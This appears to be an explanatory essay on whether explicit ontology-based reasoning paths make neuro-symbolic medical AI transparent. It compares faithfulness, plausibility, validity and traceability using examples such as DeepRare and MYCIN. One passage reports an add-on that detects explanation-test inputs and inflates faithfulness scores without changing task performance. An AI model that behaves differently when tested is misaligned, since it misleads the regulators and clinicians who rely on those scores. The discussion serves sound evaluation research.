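# Do explicit ontological reasoning paths make neuro-symbolic medical AI transparent?

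## Ontology-grounded diagnosis and the argument that it is transparent

In ontology-grounded diagnosis, software links a patient's findings to an ontology, which is a formal medical vocabulary, and uses those links to reach or explain a diagnosis. Many current versions are neuro-symbolic, meaning that a neural network extracts findings from an image, signal or clinical note, and explicit rules or logic then process those findings. The clinician sees a reasoning path, a sequence of findings, relations and rules that ends in the diagnosis. Developers often say that this path makes the system transparent, unlike an ordinary neural network, which outputs only a diagnosis and a probability.

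The contrast rests on an old division in artificial intelligence between symbolic methods and neural networks. Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence*, define symbolic methods as those that represent knowledge explicitly in a formal language, such as logic, and manipulate the symbols with algorithms. Because a person can inspect these algorithms in detail, they call symbolic systems largely self-explanatory, and they call neural networks black boxes. Neural networks, however, can learn from raw examples and tolerate errors in them, while symbolic systems are brittle but can use what experts already know. Neuro-symbolic AI is an attempt to combine the strengths of both in one system.

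### Networks, ontologies and knowledge graphs

A neural network computes its output through layers of arithmetic that use adjustable numbers called weights. For a chest X-ray, the input is a grid of pixel brightnesses, and a grid of 384 by 384 pixels has 147,456 of them. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer outputs one score per finding, such as an enlarged heart. During training, an algorithm compares these scores with the labels that radiologists gave to thousands of example images, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody programs a description of an enlarged heart into the network. Whatever it has learned about enlarged hearts is stored in a very large number of weights, none of which has a medical name.

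An ontology, by contrast, consists of names and definitions. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Model* describes the three core components of SNOMED CT, an ontology for health records. Concepts stand for clinical meanings, and each has a numeric identifier. Descriptions are the words people use for a concept. Relationships connect concepts. An "is a" relationship places a concept under a more general one, and attribute relationships add defining characteristics. For instance, "abscess of heart" has the associated morphology "abscess" and the finding site "heart structure".

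The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) has a narrower scope. It covers the abnormalities that doctors observe in patients, and researchers use it heavily for rare diseases. Both ontologies contain cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The SNOMED CT extracts here come from Find-A-Code's *Cardiomegaly 8186001*, and the HPO extracts come from copies at MIMUW, a faculty of the University of Warsaw, and Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre.

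| | SNOMED CT | Human Phenotype Ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 8186001 | HP:0001640 |
| Is a | Structural disorder of heart | Abnormal heart morphology |
| What else defines it | Finding site: entire heart. Associated morphology: enlargement | On a chest X-ray taken from back to front, or on a CT scan, the heart is at least half as wide as the chest |

For the same term, "cardiomegaly", the HPO column gives a measurement and a cut-off, whereas the SNOMED CT extract gives a body site and a kind of change. A developer who labels a network's output "cardiomegaly" therefore still has to decide which of these the label refers to.

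A knowledge graph is a network of facts whose nodes are entities and whose labelled links are relations. *A short Survey* (Zhu and Sun, 2024) describes the usual format, a triple of subject, predicate and object. "Cardiomegaly, finding site, entire heart" is one such triple. The boundary between ontologies and knowledge graphs is loose, but an ontology mainly fixes the vocabulary, while a knowledge graph uses a vocabulary to store facts, which may concern a single patient. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026), a survey of medical knowledge graphs, describes personal graphs that combine someone's health records, genetic data and lifestyle with knowledge from clinical guidelines.

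None of this is a diagnosis yet. The HPO project publishes annotations, separate from its terms, that link diseases to findings. *The Human Phenotype Ontology*, the project's description of its own work, gives the example of Marfan syndrome, which is linked to arachnodactyly (long, thin fingers), ectopia lentis (a displaced lens in the eye) and 46 other terms. Each link records only that the disease and the finding are associated, so inferring Marfan syndrome from long fingers requires someone to add a rule or a scoring method.

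### From an X-ray to "heart failure"

Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, mention a rule small enough to serve as a running example. They describe a composite diagnosis of heart failure as cardiomegaly plus pleural effusion, which is fluid in the space between the lung and the chest wall. Suppose a hospital had a system with only this rule in it. An X-ray goes in, and five things happen. (The scores are invented.)

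| Step | What happens | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network turns the pixels into two scores: cardiomegaly 0.90, pleural effusion 0.80 | Neural |
| 2 | Each score above 0.5 becomes a statement: "cardiomegaly is present", "pleural effusion is present" | Hand-over from neural to symbolic |
| 3 | The software attaches each statement to its SNOMED CT concept | Symbolic |
| 4 | The software applies the rule: if cardiomegaly and pleural effusion, then heart failure | Symbolic |
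| 5 | The screen shows both findings, the rule and the diagnosis | Display of the path |

The first two steps make up the concept extractor, the neural part that turns an image into named findings. Steps 3 and 4 are the symbolic layer. In step 3 the second statement goes to the concept in Find-A-Code's *Pleural effusion 60046008*, with the morphology "effusion" and the finding site "pleural cavity structure". In logical notation, step 4 is

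Cardiomegaly(x) ∧ PleuralEffusion(x) → HeartFailure(x),

where x is the patient and ∧ means "and".

Networks can do the neural part well by the usual measure. Almughamisi and colleagues trained theirs on 10,484 X-rays and tested it on 3,010 others. If one picks at random one test image with cardiomegaly and one without, the network gives the higher score to the right image about 98% of the time; for pleural effusion the figure is about 96%. These numbers measure agreement with the radiologists' labels. They leave open which features of the image the scores depend on. (The published system is also more complicated than the toy, and its rules do a different job: they work on the outputs of a classifier that has already made its predictions.)

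The rule is a toy example and is unfit for diagnosis. *Cardiomegaly* (2025), from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), describes an enlarged heart as nonspecific because it occurs in chronic heart failure and in several diseases of the heart muscle. NLM's *Pleural Effusion* (2025) describes an effusion as a sign of disease, not a diagnosis in itself. CISMeF's *Pleural Effusion*, an entry in a French medical catalogue, lists lung infections, tumours, connective tissue disorders and injuries among the usual causes, along with congestive heart failure. So a patient with a heart muscle disease and a chest infection could meet both of the rule's conditions without being in heart failure.

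But a doctor can make this objection after one look at the screen, because the rule is written in words and anyone with the medical knowledge can see what is wrong with it. No one could find the same mistake by looking at a network's weights. This is a real advantage of symbolic systems, and the case for transparency starts from it.

Real reasoning paths are often longer. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) illustrate symbolic reasoning with a chain of three rules. Under the first, raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea point to a serious problem inside the skull. Under the second, a CT scan without bleeding or swelling excludes a haemorrhage. The third combines these two results to derive a suspected ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked vessel. A reader can dispute any one of these rules.

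### What developers claim

Recent papers make strong claims about the transparency of neuro-symbolic medical AI. Wang (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Predicting Treatment Outcomes in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, combines a knowledge graph of eye disease with neural networks and a language model, and writes that the framework provides "transparent, traceable decision pathways". Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, use SNOMED CT in a system that predicts in-hospital deaths among patients with acute heart failure. They write that neuro-symbolic methods using clinical ontologies "can create more causal and faithful explanations", a claim about such methods in general. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, describe a rule layer whose statements "explicitly articulate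 the model's clinical rationale".

The claim is also common outside medicine. The survey *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2023) reports that writers often count "inherent interpretability" among the main advantages of neuro-symbolic AI.

"Traceable", "faithful" and "transparent" mean different things. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output, is the most demanding of the three, and the evidence often falls short of showing it. Wang reports that high-confidence rules in the knowledge graph supported more than 85% of the predictions in a pilot cohort of ten patients. The cohort is small, and the measurement does not establish faithfulness, because a rule can agree with a prediction without having helped produce it.

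### The argument in four premises

Here, "transparent" means that a clinician can learn from the path why the system gave this diagnosis and can judge from the path whether to rely on it. Reconstructed with this definition, the argument needs four premises.

1. The displayed path produced the output. If it did not, the clinician is reading a story about a diagnosis that came about in some other way.
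2. Each symbol means what its name says. If "cardiomegaly" in fact stands for some other feature of the image, the clinician learns a false reason even though the software applied the rule correctly.
3. Nothing outside the path affected the output. If something else did, the path gives at best a part of the reason, and the clinician cannot tell how large a part.
4. The reader can check the path and notice when it is wrong. If clinicians accept wrong paths as readily as right ones, the information is on the screen but does not help anyone decide when to rely on the system.

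The first and third premises look similar, but one can be true while the other is false. Suppose the hospital improves its toy system by averaging the rule's output with a second score for heart failure, which the network computes directly from the pixels. The rule still contributes to every diagnosis, so the path isn't made up. But on some X-rays the second score will determine the diagnosis, and the screen will look the same as before.

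In the original toy example, both of these premises hold by construction. The output depends only on two yes-or-no values, which anyone can confirm by reading the program. Testing the second premise requires experiments on the network, because the program contains the word "cardiomegaly" but doesn't specify what the network responds to, and testing the fourth requires experiments on people.

The premises do not require the rules to be true, so a system can be fully transparent and medically wrong, as the toy system is. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey of imaging systems with built-in explanations, warns that incomplete or outdated medical knowledge may spread errors through the reasoning that depends on it. Transparency is supposed to let somebody catch such errors, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise.

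### Interpretable by design, and the sceptical reply

Writers on these systems move between two positions. The first is that a neuro-symbolic model is interpretable by design because its structure guarantees a faithful account of each prediction. The most careful recent version comes from a workshop that CNRS, the French national research organisation, held in October 2026. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) states that such models can "typically be regarded as interpretable by design", provided that the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols have the same meanings in the neural and symbolic components.

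Their reason is that the named symbols act as a bottleneck between the network and the diagnosis. A user can trace which symbols led to a prediction and change them. If a radiologist sees no effusion on the film and sets that finding to "absent", the toy system withdraws its diagnosis of heart failure. This requires an explicit symbolic layer that the system still uses when it makes predictions. Some developers use medical rules only during training, to penalize outputs that break them, which leaves no separate reasoning step to inspect.

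The two conditions match the premises fairly well. Shared meaning is the same as the second premise. The bottleneck, where it is real, secures the first and third. Bounded complexity helps with the fourth, since Marra and colleagues point out that symbolic solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, and a trace of that length would be accurate but useless to a clinician. Bounded complexity doesn't fully secure the fourth premise, though, because a tired reader may agree with a wrong path even when it contains only two findings and one rule.

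The sceptical position starts from the network, and much of its material comes from the same workshop paper. Marra and colleagues grant that a trace of the rules describes the symbolic step faithfully, but add that it does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. A model can satisfy every rule and give correct answers while its symbols mean something other than their names, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Its scores can also mean something other than their labels. Suppose the toy system multiplied its two scores and reported heart failure at 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. As Marra and colleagues note, a product gives the probability of two events occurring together if the events are independent. An enlarged heart and an effusion often have the same cause, so they are not independent, and 0.72 would not be the probability that both are present, let alone the probability of heart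 failure.

The two sides mostly agree about the rule layer itself but disagree about how much of the diagnosis happens there. In the toy system, the network does nearly all the difficult work of telling an enlarged heart from a normal one and fluid from a shadow, and the rule only joins the two findings with an "and". A sceptic will say that the path explains the easy part. A defender can answer that a radiologist can look for two named findings on the film, which is more than a bare "heart failure, 0.72" offers. That answer is good as long as the names are right and the radiologist does look. The workshop paper sets out positions and reports no experiments of its own, so each system still has to be tested against the paper's conditions.

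## Faithful, plausible, valid and traceable explanations

Such tests need narrower terms than "transparent". Besides being faithful to the computation, an explanation can be plausible, medically valid or traceable. It is plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. It is medically valid if its medical claims are true, both in general and of the patient in question. It is traceable if a reader can follow each stated step to a recorded source or rule.

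Each property compares the explanation with something different (the software, a reader, the medical facts or a set of records), so any one can hold while the other three fail. The table gives four invented explanations that might appear on screen beside the diagnosis "heart failure". In all four cases, the patient's heart and lungs look normal, and a network computed the diagnosis directly from the pixels by responding to a metal marker that radiographers at one hospital place in the corner of the film.

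| Only this holds | Text on the screen | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | "Marker in upper left corner: +2.3" | The network did rely on the marker. No doctor would accept the reason, it is bad medicine, and no guideline or written rule stands behind the number. |
| Plausibility | "Enlarged heart with fluid on both sides, typical of heart failure" | It reads like a radiologist's report. But the findings are false, the network did not use them, and the sentence has no source. |
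| Medical validity | "The heart has four chambers" | The statement is true. It persuades nobody of the diagnosis, played no part in it and comes without a source. |
| Traceability | "Rule 14 of the hospital rule file: over 60, therefore heart failure" | Anyone can look up rule 14. It is absurd as medicine, and the software stopped using it years ago. |

Real explanations usually have several of these properties at once, which makes a missing one easy to overlook. The toy system's path, for instance, is faithful and traceable but visibly wrong as medicine. An unfaithful path is harder to catch, because it can be plausible, valid and traceable even when the diagnosis came from the marker, and nothing on the screen would show this. Faithfulness fails whenever one of the first three premises of the transparency argument fails, and the other three properties cannot make up for it.

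### Why expert approval does not show faithfulness

The usual reference for the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations is an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. The distinction predates their piece. They trace the term "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper and list near-synonyms that other researchers had used, including "fidelity", "trustworthy" and "accountability". They complained that researchers kept confusing the two properties, often without saying which one they had measured. One of their examples is a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then attaches similar ones to a model's decisions. This training makes the texts plausible without ensuring that they are faithful.

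Their rules for testing faithfulness follow from the definitions. A test should not use human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Nor should it compare the explanation with the correct answer, since a faithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis ought to show how the model went wrong.

Even if an explanation improves users' decisions, that does not show it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the system computed its output.

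Experiments on a medical task have also found that an explanation can have one of the two properties without the other. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) included articles on randomised trials in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. From these articles, a model had to infer whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. The researchers scored the words that each explanation method picked out by how well they agreed with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and by how far the model's confidence fell when those words were deleted.

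| Method of picking words | Agreement with annotators (0 to 1) | Fall in confidence after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.506 | −0.002 |
| Gradients | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| Random | 0.014 | −0.001 |

Attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that are often taken to show which words it uses, matched the annotators' choices far better than chance. But deleting the words with the highest weights affected the model no more than deleting random ones. The gradient method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word, picked words that mattered somewhat more to the model but that annotators had almost never marked. A reviewer who judged the two methods by how plausible their explanations looked would therefore have chosen attention, the less faithful one. The classifier was weak and the falls in confidence were small, so this example illustrates the problem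 but doesn't establish a general rule.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verifying, and they give attention weights as an example where that claim had been called into question. This is less of a problem for rule systems than it may seem. The toy system can be verified by reading a few lines of code, though a system with a language model or a second network in the loop requires experiments. They expect such experiments to give graded answers, because an explanation simplifies the computation and some input will always expose a mismatch. A useful result would be a degree of faithfulness for a particular task or region of inputs, such as one group of diseases.

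### Testing by intervention

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the input, path or knowledge, made to see whether the output changes. Write p(x) for the score that a system gives its diagnosis on the full input x, and r for the findings or steps that the explanation names. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures (the names are slightly adapted here):

necessity = p(x) − p(x without r)

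sufficiency gap = p(x) − p(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness value means that the system depended on the material named in the explanation. A sufficiency gap near zero means that this material alone is enough to support the output.

The two measures detect different faults, as the averaged version of the toy system shows. Suppose both findings are present, so the rule gives 1, and the second score, from the pixels, is 0.9. The output is the mean, 0.95. Deleting the effusion changes the rule's result to 0 and lowers the output to 0.45, a necessity of 0.50, so the path clearly matters. Keeping the path and setting the second score to zero gives an output of 0.50, a sufficiency gap of 0.45. Almost half of the original output therefore came from the second score, which the screen does not show, and the necessity test alone would not have detected this.

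A third kind of test, the counterfactual test, changes a finding and checks whether the path and the output change together. If a tester deletes "pleural effusion" from a patient's note, a language model may well drop the effusion from its explanation and also rank heart failure lower. Because both depend on the note, this would happen even if the explanation had no influence on the diagnosis. To test for that influence, the tester has to leave the patient's data alone and edit the path.

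Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, did this for language models outside medicine. They chose tasks in which the model first fills in a checklist or similar structure m and then gives a decision y, and in which a fixed calculation C determines what decision the structure implies. They then changed the structure to m\*, left the input as it was, and asked for a new decision y\*. Two measures result:

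self-consistency = share of cases in which y = C(m)

strong faithfulness = share of cases in which y = C(m) and y\* = C(m\*)

Somov and colleagues ran twelve openly available models on four tasks. On three of them, strong faithfulness was on average about 20 percentage points lower than self-consistency. On a fact-checking task, Qwen-3 32B's verdict matched its own checklist in 85% of cases, but matched both the original and the edited checklist in only 50%. When the same model graded chemistry answers with a rubric, the figures were 85% and 75%. Somov and colleagues link the difference to how much the model needs the structure. Models could usually judge the factual claims without a checklist, whereas grading requires adding up the rubric scores.

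Part of the gap could arise because a model may rely on its checklist but add it up wrongly. When the models instead handed the checklist to an external tool that computed the decision, the gap largely disappeared. A symbolic layer that computes the diagnosis from named findings does the same job as that tool.

### What the tests miss

The necessity test fails when causes are redundant. Suppose the hospital adds a second rule to the original toy system, which diagnoses heart failure from a raised blood level of natriuretic peptide, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. The software tries the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies. A patient with an enlarged heart, an effusion and a raised hormone level gets the diagnosis from the X-ray rule. If the X-ray rule is deleted and the case is run again, the software reaches the blood-test rule and gives the same diagnosis.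 The X-ray rule therefore has a necessity of zero, even though it produced the original diagnosis. The blood-test rule passes the sufficiency test, although it did not run in the original case.

Deleting both rules at once would reveal the redundancy, but a ten-step path has 1,023 possible combinations of steps to delete. With explicit rules, it is easier to check a log of which rules ran. A language model keeps no such log of named steps. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that deleting single steps cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information the model still has. They add that a changed output does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. They call faithfulness the most weakly covered part of clinical evaluation and found only one medical study that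 used step deletion, on multiple-choice questions.

An explanation can be sufficient without explaining anything. One that includes the whole patient record has a gap of zero, and so does a path that already contains its own conclusion. If a tester gives a language model the line "these findings indicate heart failure" and the model answers "heart failure", the tester learns only that the model can repeat a conclusion it was given.

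Deletion also creates strange inputs. A chest X-ray with a grey rectangle over the heart, or a note with every third sentence removed, is unlike anything in the network's training data, and its score may change just because the input is unusual. Developers could exploit this. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an add-on that detects which kind of test input a model is receiving and lets the model respond accordingly. On the same task of reading trial reports, the necessity score for attention weights rose from 0.13 to 0.61 while the model's performance on the task did not change. A regulator who set a pass mark on this score alone could end up with systems designed to meet it.

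Counterfactual tests require someone to know what the edited path implies. This is simple for a rubric or a rule, but much harder for a paragraph that weighs eight symptoms against three rare diseases, where experts might disagree about what should follow if one symptom were removed.

The measures can also contradict one another. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that necessity, sufficiency and a third common measure, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every input a numerical weight, and measures how badly those weights predict the change in the score when the input changes slightly. In their view, "faithful" leaves open what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the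 results. They therefore do not single out one measure as the right one. Whoever runs the test has to justify those choices for the setting.

They build on a later proposal by Jacovi and Goldberg that an explanation should be faithful to the causal chain that people take it to describe. Most doctors who see a screen showing two findings, an arrow, a rule and a diagnosis will think that the software reached the diagnosis by applying that rule to those findings. The tests should address this specific claim, because a general result that the named findings "matter" to the output is weaker.

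### DeepRare: what the physicians scored

One of the most prominent claims of traceable reasoning concerns DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*). A language model takes a patient's symptoms, as free text or as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, and any genetic data. The model searches the medical literature and a bank of earlier cases, calls specialised diagnostic programs, and produces a ranked list of diseases, each with a written rationale and links to sources. When the system had only the ontology terms, the top-ranked disease was correct in 57% of cases, averaged across its benchmarks, against 33% for the next best method.

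The abstract of *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, February 2026) reports that experts agreed with 95.4% of the system's reasoning chains, "confirming their validity and traceability". The methods describe a narrower evaluation, in which ten senior physicians took part and three of them reviewed each of 180 cases. They saw the patient's information, the system's diagnosis and its list of references, and judged whether each article, case report or website cited was reliable and directly relevant to that diagnosis. The 95.4% is the average accuracy of the references by this definition. Elsewhere Zhao and colleagues call this property "evidence factuality", which is a better name for it.

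So the physicians did not score the reasoning steps. Their verdict is good evidence for traceability, since it means that the links nearly always led to a real and respectable source on the right subject. The exceptions included web addresses that the model had made up, despite a filter for dead links. The verdict is partial evidence for medical validity, because a sound article about a disease can accompany a poor argument that this patient has it.

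In Zhao and colleagues' own study of failures, three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from the top five. They attributed 41% of these to wrong weighting, where the logic was sound but the system had, for example, given too much weight to a non-specific antibody result and too little to a very low alkaline phosphatase, a far more telling finding. Only 2.5% involved a factual error in the reasoning, and another 2.5% a misuse of the retrieved evidence.

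By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, the 95.4% is not evidence of faithfulness, because the physicians could not see what produced the list. The order of DeepRare's steps gives some reason to doubt that the rationale is faithful. DeepRare first makes a tentative list of diseases, then searches for literature about them, then checks the list against everything it has found and settles the ranking. The language model writes the rationale after that. In the published equations, this last step leaves the list unchanged, so the rationale is a post hoc explanation. It may still be accurate, since the model writes it from the same collected information. But the rationale cannot have caused the ranking, and some of the articles it cites were retrieved because the disease was already on the list.

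In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in language models that retrieve documents and cite them. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, the document must also have had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" and cite a document that says so. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have generated it from its training data and then found a document to match. The output is identical in both cases, so checking the document can't show which one happened.

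In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were of the second kind, which they call post-rationalised. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with an added control and got a lower figure, roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Neither team tested a diagnostic system, so neither figure measures how often DeepRare does this, but both show that the problem is common enough to need testing for.

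DeepRare's developers did run one kind of intervention. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the full system ranked the right disease first in 55% of cases on five public datasets, compared with 26% for GPT-4o alone, so retrieval and tools make a large difference overall. But this comparison doesn't show whether the article cited for a given patient affected that patient's diagnosis. A tester could find out by deleting the article from the system's memory, or replacing its content with a description of another disease, and rerunning the final ranking. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, similarly limit their scoring scheme for doctors to the reasoning expressed in the response, and leave the process behind it to a separate interventional study.

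### The Das engine: complete traces and their limits

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, 2026) makes a more modest claim about a more rigid system. An existing program scores each patient for dengue, malaria and influenza by matching findings to a knowledge graph. Das's explanation engine takes those scores as fixed and turns the data behind them into a trace of rule applications. It also derives recommendations from the trace, such as a confirmatory blood test. The first version of the paper, from October 2026, covers 6,720 patients, with one trace per disease for each, and reports that all 20,160 traces were complete.

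A trace is "complete" if each step contains its premises, the rule's identifier, the conclusion, and a reason or source. The audit checked only that these fields were present, so a step that applied a medically false rule would pass if its fields were filled in. According to Das, the results establish that others can audit the system, "not clinical correctness or utility", and "proof" in the title refers to an inspectable record, with no independent check of the logic.

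Within those limits, the audit is useful. It found 3,036 rows of data in which one table listed a measurement as observed and another listed it as missing, all in three recurring patterns. In a later version of the paper, Das deliberately damaged traces with errors such as false premises, unknown rule numbers and nonexistent sources. The checking program caught all 450 damaged traces and accepted all 90 intact ones, so the system passed these tests of traceability. But the checker does not examine whether a cited source supports the rule that cites it, and the two clinicians who reviewed the medical content looked only at the policy for recommendations.

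The later version also includes an intervention that bears on faithfulness. The engine normally distinguishes unmeasured findings from measured ones that the knowledge graph only partly represents. When Das merged the two categories and reran 90 traces, the recommended actions changed in 20. In ten dengue traces, a partly represented sign of thickening blood now counted as unmeasured, which switched off the rule for warning signs and replaced urgent review with advice to rest and drink fluids. The recommendations therefore depend on the states and rules in the trace. But completeness guarantees little, because a trace can have every field filled in and still recommend rest and fluids instead of urgent review.

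None of this applies to the disease scores. One patient in the paper has a dengue score of 0.4993. The engine reports that score and explains the evidence around it, but by design it cannot change the score, so its trace is a post hoc account of it. Whether the trace is also faithful depends on the upstream program. Das argues in *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026), his paper on that program, that its explanations are intrinsic because they display the same quantities that directly produce the score. If the code does what the paper describes, an auditor could confirm this by recomputing 0.4993 from the displayed quantities, without a physician's opinion or a deletion test.

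## Systems in which the rules compute the diagnosis

Systems that compute a result from explicit rules or formulas can display the steps they ran, so an auditor can recompute the result. They are the strongest support for the first premise of the transparency argument, that the displayed path produced the output. The oldest of them contain no neural network, so examining them reveals what a clinician can fail to learn even from an entirely accurate path.

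### MYCIN's rules and the reasons behind them

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. From early on, they planned for it to give explanations. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, argues that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions.

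MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind a case of meningitis. It looked up the rules that could settle the goal and turned their conditions into questions for the doctor. Instead of answering a question, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule that needed the answer. A second WHY brought up the next rule in the chain. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reproduces a dialogue that begins with the question of whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. Three WHYs lead to rule 543, which suggests *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1) if a patient has bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available and the patient is taking corticosteroids.

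This trace is faithful, since MYCIN did need the answer for exactly these rules. But Clancey found that it explained little when he tried to teach medical students with the same rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. Rule 543 links steroids to *E. coli* without including the reason, which is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Another rule bars tetracycline for children under eight, but omits that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when an infection is more dangerous than stained teeth. MYCIN had no record of the reason, so it could not print it or recognise an exception.

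The trace also left out the strategy. Rule 535 requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic, but only alcoholism is evidence about the bacteria. The rule's author put the age condition first to stop the program from asking about alcoholism in children, yet on the screen both conditions appear as reasons for the diagnosis. MYCIN also tried competing rules in numerical order, so it might ask about alcohol before steroids simply because 535 is smaller than 543. A doctor could easily take that order for a judgement about which cause was more likely.

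According to Clancey, the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mix probability with costs and benefits. The 0.4 beside *E. coli* may therefore partly reflect how bad it would be to leave *E. coli* untreated, and the reader cannot separate this from the probability.

A modern ontology would fix some of this. MYCIN's knowledge base never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium, and ontologies supply such "is a" relations. Clancey shows how they help with a rule that leads from a low white blood cell count to *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*. With the intermediate concepts written out, the count indicates a shortage of white cells, which is a form of immunosuppression, which makes the patient a compromised host. Compromised hosts catch infections from organisms already in the body, including these three bacteria. But the step from compromised host to infection is causal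 rather than an "is a" relation, and somebody still has to write it down. That may be difficult, because Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they believed in and followed was correct.

MYCIN can fairly be defended as a consultant, because a specialist in infectious diseases already knows about steroids and immunity and does not need the program to explain them. Clancey accepts that a good explanation stops at concepts the reader already knows. But this defence makes transparency depend on the reader. Looking back in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey concludes that a "glass box" is a relation between the design and the practices of the people who use it, not a property of the representation itself.

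### Correct arithmetic on a wrong finding

MYCIN got its findings from a doctor at a keyboard. If a neural network supplies them instead, a calculation can be fully visible and correct while its result is far off. A likelihood-ratio calculation shows by how much. LIRICAL, a program for diagnosing rare genetic diseases, works in this manner with terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, and displays how much each finding contributes. The likelihood ratio of a finding is

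LR = (share of patients with the disease who have the finding) / (share of people without the disease who have it).

A finding in 50% of patients with the disease and 1% of other people has a ratio of 50. Ratios below 1 count against the disease. To combine several findings, the software converts the prior probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplies:

final odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃.

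Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, so the prior odds are 1/999, and the patient's three findings have likelihood ratios of 50, 20 and 0.5. Suppose also that a network extracted the second finding from a clinical note, but the sentence it came from was about the patient's brother.

| | Product of the ratios | Final odds | Probability of the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the wrong finding | 50 × 20 × 0.5 = 500 | 500/999 ≈ 0.50 | 33% |
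| Without it | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 25/999 ≈ 0.025 | 2.4% |

The software would display the first row, and it would have used every number in that row. The arithmetic is faithful in both rows, but only the second row describes the patient. If the note showed that the patient definitely lacks the finding, the probability would be even lower, because the absence of a finding has its own ratio, which is below 1 in this case.

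Nothing in the calculation itself looks wrong. But the display shows that this item multiplied the odds by 20, so a doctor with time to check only one or two items against the note knows to check this one first.

The same error can occur when every finding is correct. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it. The Human Phenotype Ontology places "cardiomegaly" under "abnormal heart morphology", so every patient with the first has the second. If those were the findings with ratios of 50 and 20, the broader term would add no information, and the correct result would again be 2.4%. Software can avoid this error by discarding any term that a more specific one implies. Findings that only tend to occur together are harder to handle because the ontology does not record how strongly they are associated.

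### Rules with learned weights

Hand-written rules like MYCIN's are either satisfied or not. Logical neural networks keep the form of a rule but let training adjust how much each condition counts. Every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1, and "and" becomes a formula. For conditions with truth values x₁, x₂ and so on,

AND(x₁, x₂, …) = clamp(β − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ)),

where clamp replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The quantity 1 − xᵢ is the amount by which condition i falls short of being true. The weight wᵢ determines how heavily the formula penalises that shortfall, and β is the value from which it subtracts the penalties.

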